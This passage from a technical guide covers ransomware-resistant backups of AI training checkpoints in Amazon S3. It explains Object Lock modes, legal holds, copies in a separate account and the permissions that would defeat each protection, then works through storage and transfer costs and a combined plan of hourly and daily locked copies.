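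This option suits a finished model that a lab plans to use for an unknown length of time. It is less suitable for hourly checkpoints. Keeping 30 days of 5 TB checkpoints would mean storing 720 copies, or 3,600 TB. A lock for a fixed number of days is simpler for files the lab expects to replace within hours.

S3 also has an older feature, the legal hold, which has no end date. Anyone with the s3:PutObjectLegalHold permission can remove the hold, and the object then loses its protection immediately unless it has another lock.

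### Copies in a separate account

A copy in a separate account can survive even if an intruder takes over the training account completely. AWS suggests making such copies with S3 replication, which copies new objects automatically, or with AWS Backup, which runs on a schedule.

An intruder who gets permission to delete versions in the backup account can destroy the copy if it isn't locked. An intruder in the training account could get that permission if staff there can take on an administrator role in the backup account. Changing the replication settings in the training account could stop new copies from arriving, but wouldn't delete the old ones.

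Automatic replication can also copy damaged files. Blocking SSE-C on the backup bucket stops S3 from replicating objects encrypted that way, but it doesn't stop files that an intruder encrypted with separate software. Those could reach the backup as new versions, so the backup bucket needs its own versioning and locks.

| Protection | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Versioning | s3:DeleteObjectVersion or s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration |
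| Object Lock, governance mode | s3:BypassGovernanceRetention together with s3:DeleteObjectVersion |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | No S3 permission; only closing the account |
| Unlocked copy in a separate account | s3:DeleteObjectVersion in that account, or a role that includes it |

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends testing recovery regularly. A useful test for a checkpoint is to restore every file to a new bucket and resume training from the restored copy for a few steps. A backup missing one of several hundred files may look complete in a file listing but fail to load.

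### What the copies cost

A lab that saves a 5 TB checkpoint every hour and keeps each one for seven days has 168 copies:

24 × 7 × 5 TB = 840 TB

If it locks only one save a day for seven days, the locked copies take up much less space:

7 × 5 TB = 35 TB

Priyanka (2026), in *S3 cost calculator*, gives a price of $0.023 per GB per month for the first 50 TB of standard storage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 above 500 TB. Amazon counts a GB as 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, so 840 TB is about 782,300 billable GB:

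(51,200 × $0.023) + (460,800 × $0.022) + (270,300 × $0.021) ≈ $17,000 a month

The 35 TB is about 32,600 billable GB:

32,600 × $0.023 ≈ $750 a month

Amazon's cheaper storage classes wouldn't reduce these bills, because they charge for a minimum of 30 to 180 days even if the customer deletes the file sooner. Keeping one 5 TB checkpoint for a week costs about $25 in standard storage. At Priyanka's prices, it would cost between $28 and $58 in the cheaper classes, before any retrieval fees.

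A backup's location also affects its cost. AWS's pricing page, *Amazon S3*, lists transfers between buckets in the same region as free, even across accounts. Sending data from Oregon to Northern Virginia costs $0.02 per GB, or about $93 per checkpoint. Sending one copy a day would add about $2,800 a month, more than three times the cost of storing the seven copies.

### Weighing storage against lost training

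A training run can continue at first after its stored checkpoints are re-encrypted, because the training machines hold the current weights and optimizer state in memory. If the lab notices before the run stops, it can replace the stolen credential and save a new checkpoint to a clean bucket. If the run stops first and has to restart from an older checkpoint, the lab loses the work done since that checkpoint.

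In the worst case, every unlocked save is gone. With one locked save a day, the lab loses up to 24 hours of training, or 12 on average. With every hourly save locked, it loses up to one hour, or 30 minutes on average. On a cluster of 16,384 processors, about the size of Meta's for Llama 3, the average difference is:

11.5 hours × 16,384 ≈ 188,000 processor-hours

Locking every save costs about $16,200 a month more than locking one a day. If the lab expected one such attack every month, the extra expense would be worthwhile as long as a processor-hour cost more than about 9 cents. If it expected one every five years, a processor-hour would have to cost more than about $5. Successful attacks of this kind appear to be rare, so a week of hourly copies may well cost more than it saves.

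A better plan is to lock each hourly save for a day and to lock one save from each day for a week. This takes 31 copies, 24 hourly ones and seven daily ones, with the daily ones in a separate bucket.

| Plan | Copies | Storage | Monthly cost | Most training lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly save for seven days | 168 | 840 TB | $17,000 | 1 hour |
| One save a day for seven days | 7 | 35 TB | $750 | 24 hours |
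| Hourly saves for one day, daily saves for seven | 31 | 155 TB | $3,200 | 1 hour if the lab acts within a day; otherwise up to 24 hours |

The combined plan costs about $2,500 a month more than the daily copies alone. With one attack every five years, it would pay for itself if a processor-hour cost more than about 79 cents and the lab noticed the attack within a day. It is reasonable to assume the lab would notice that quickly on a large run, which restarts often. On a small cluster, the daily copies are probably enough, since with 256 processors the combined plan saves an average of only about 2,900 processor-hours.

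The lab can carry out the combined plan with two buckets. The training job writes to a bucket with a one-day default lock, and the lab copies one save a day to a bucket with a seven-day lock in the backup account. The job never needs permission to set or change a lock.

### Backups don't prevent theft

These copies help a lab recover a lost checkpoint, though they don't stop an intruder from stealing one. Object Lock prevents deletion but doesn't restrict reading.

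Extra copies can make theft easier, because an intruder needs only one of the 31 and may choose the one the lab watches least. The backup account therefore needs its own data event logging and alarms, and GuardDuty if the lab relies on it. Few people routinely need to read the backups, so the lab can give read access only to a recovery role and raise an alert whenever someone uses that role.

The lab can also encrypt the backups with SSE-KMS, so that anyone trying to steal them needs permission to use the encryption key as well as permission to read the files. But the lab would lose the backups if the key were deleted, so it has to protect the key as carefully as the files.
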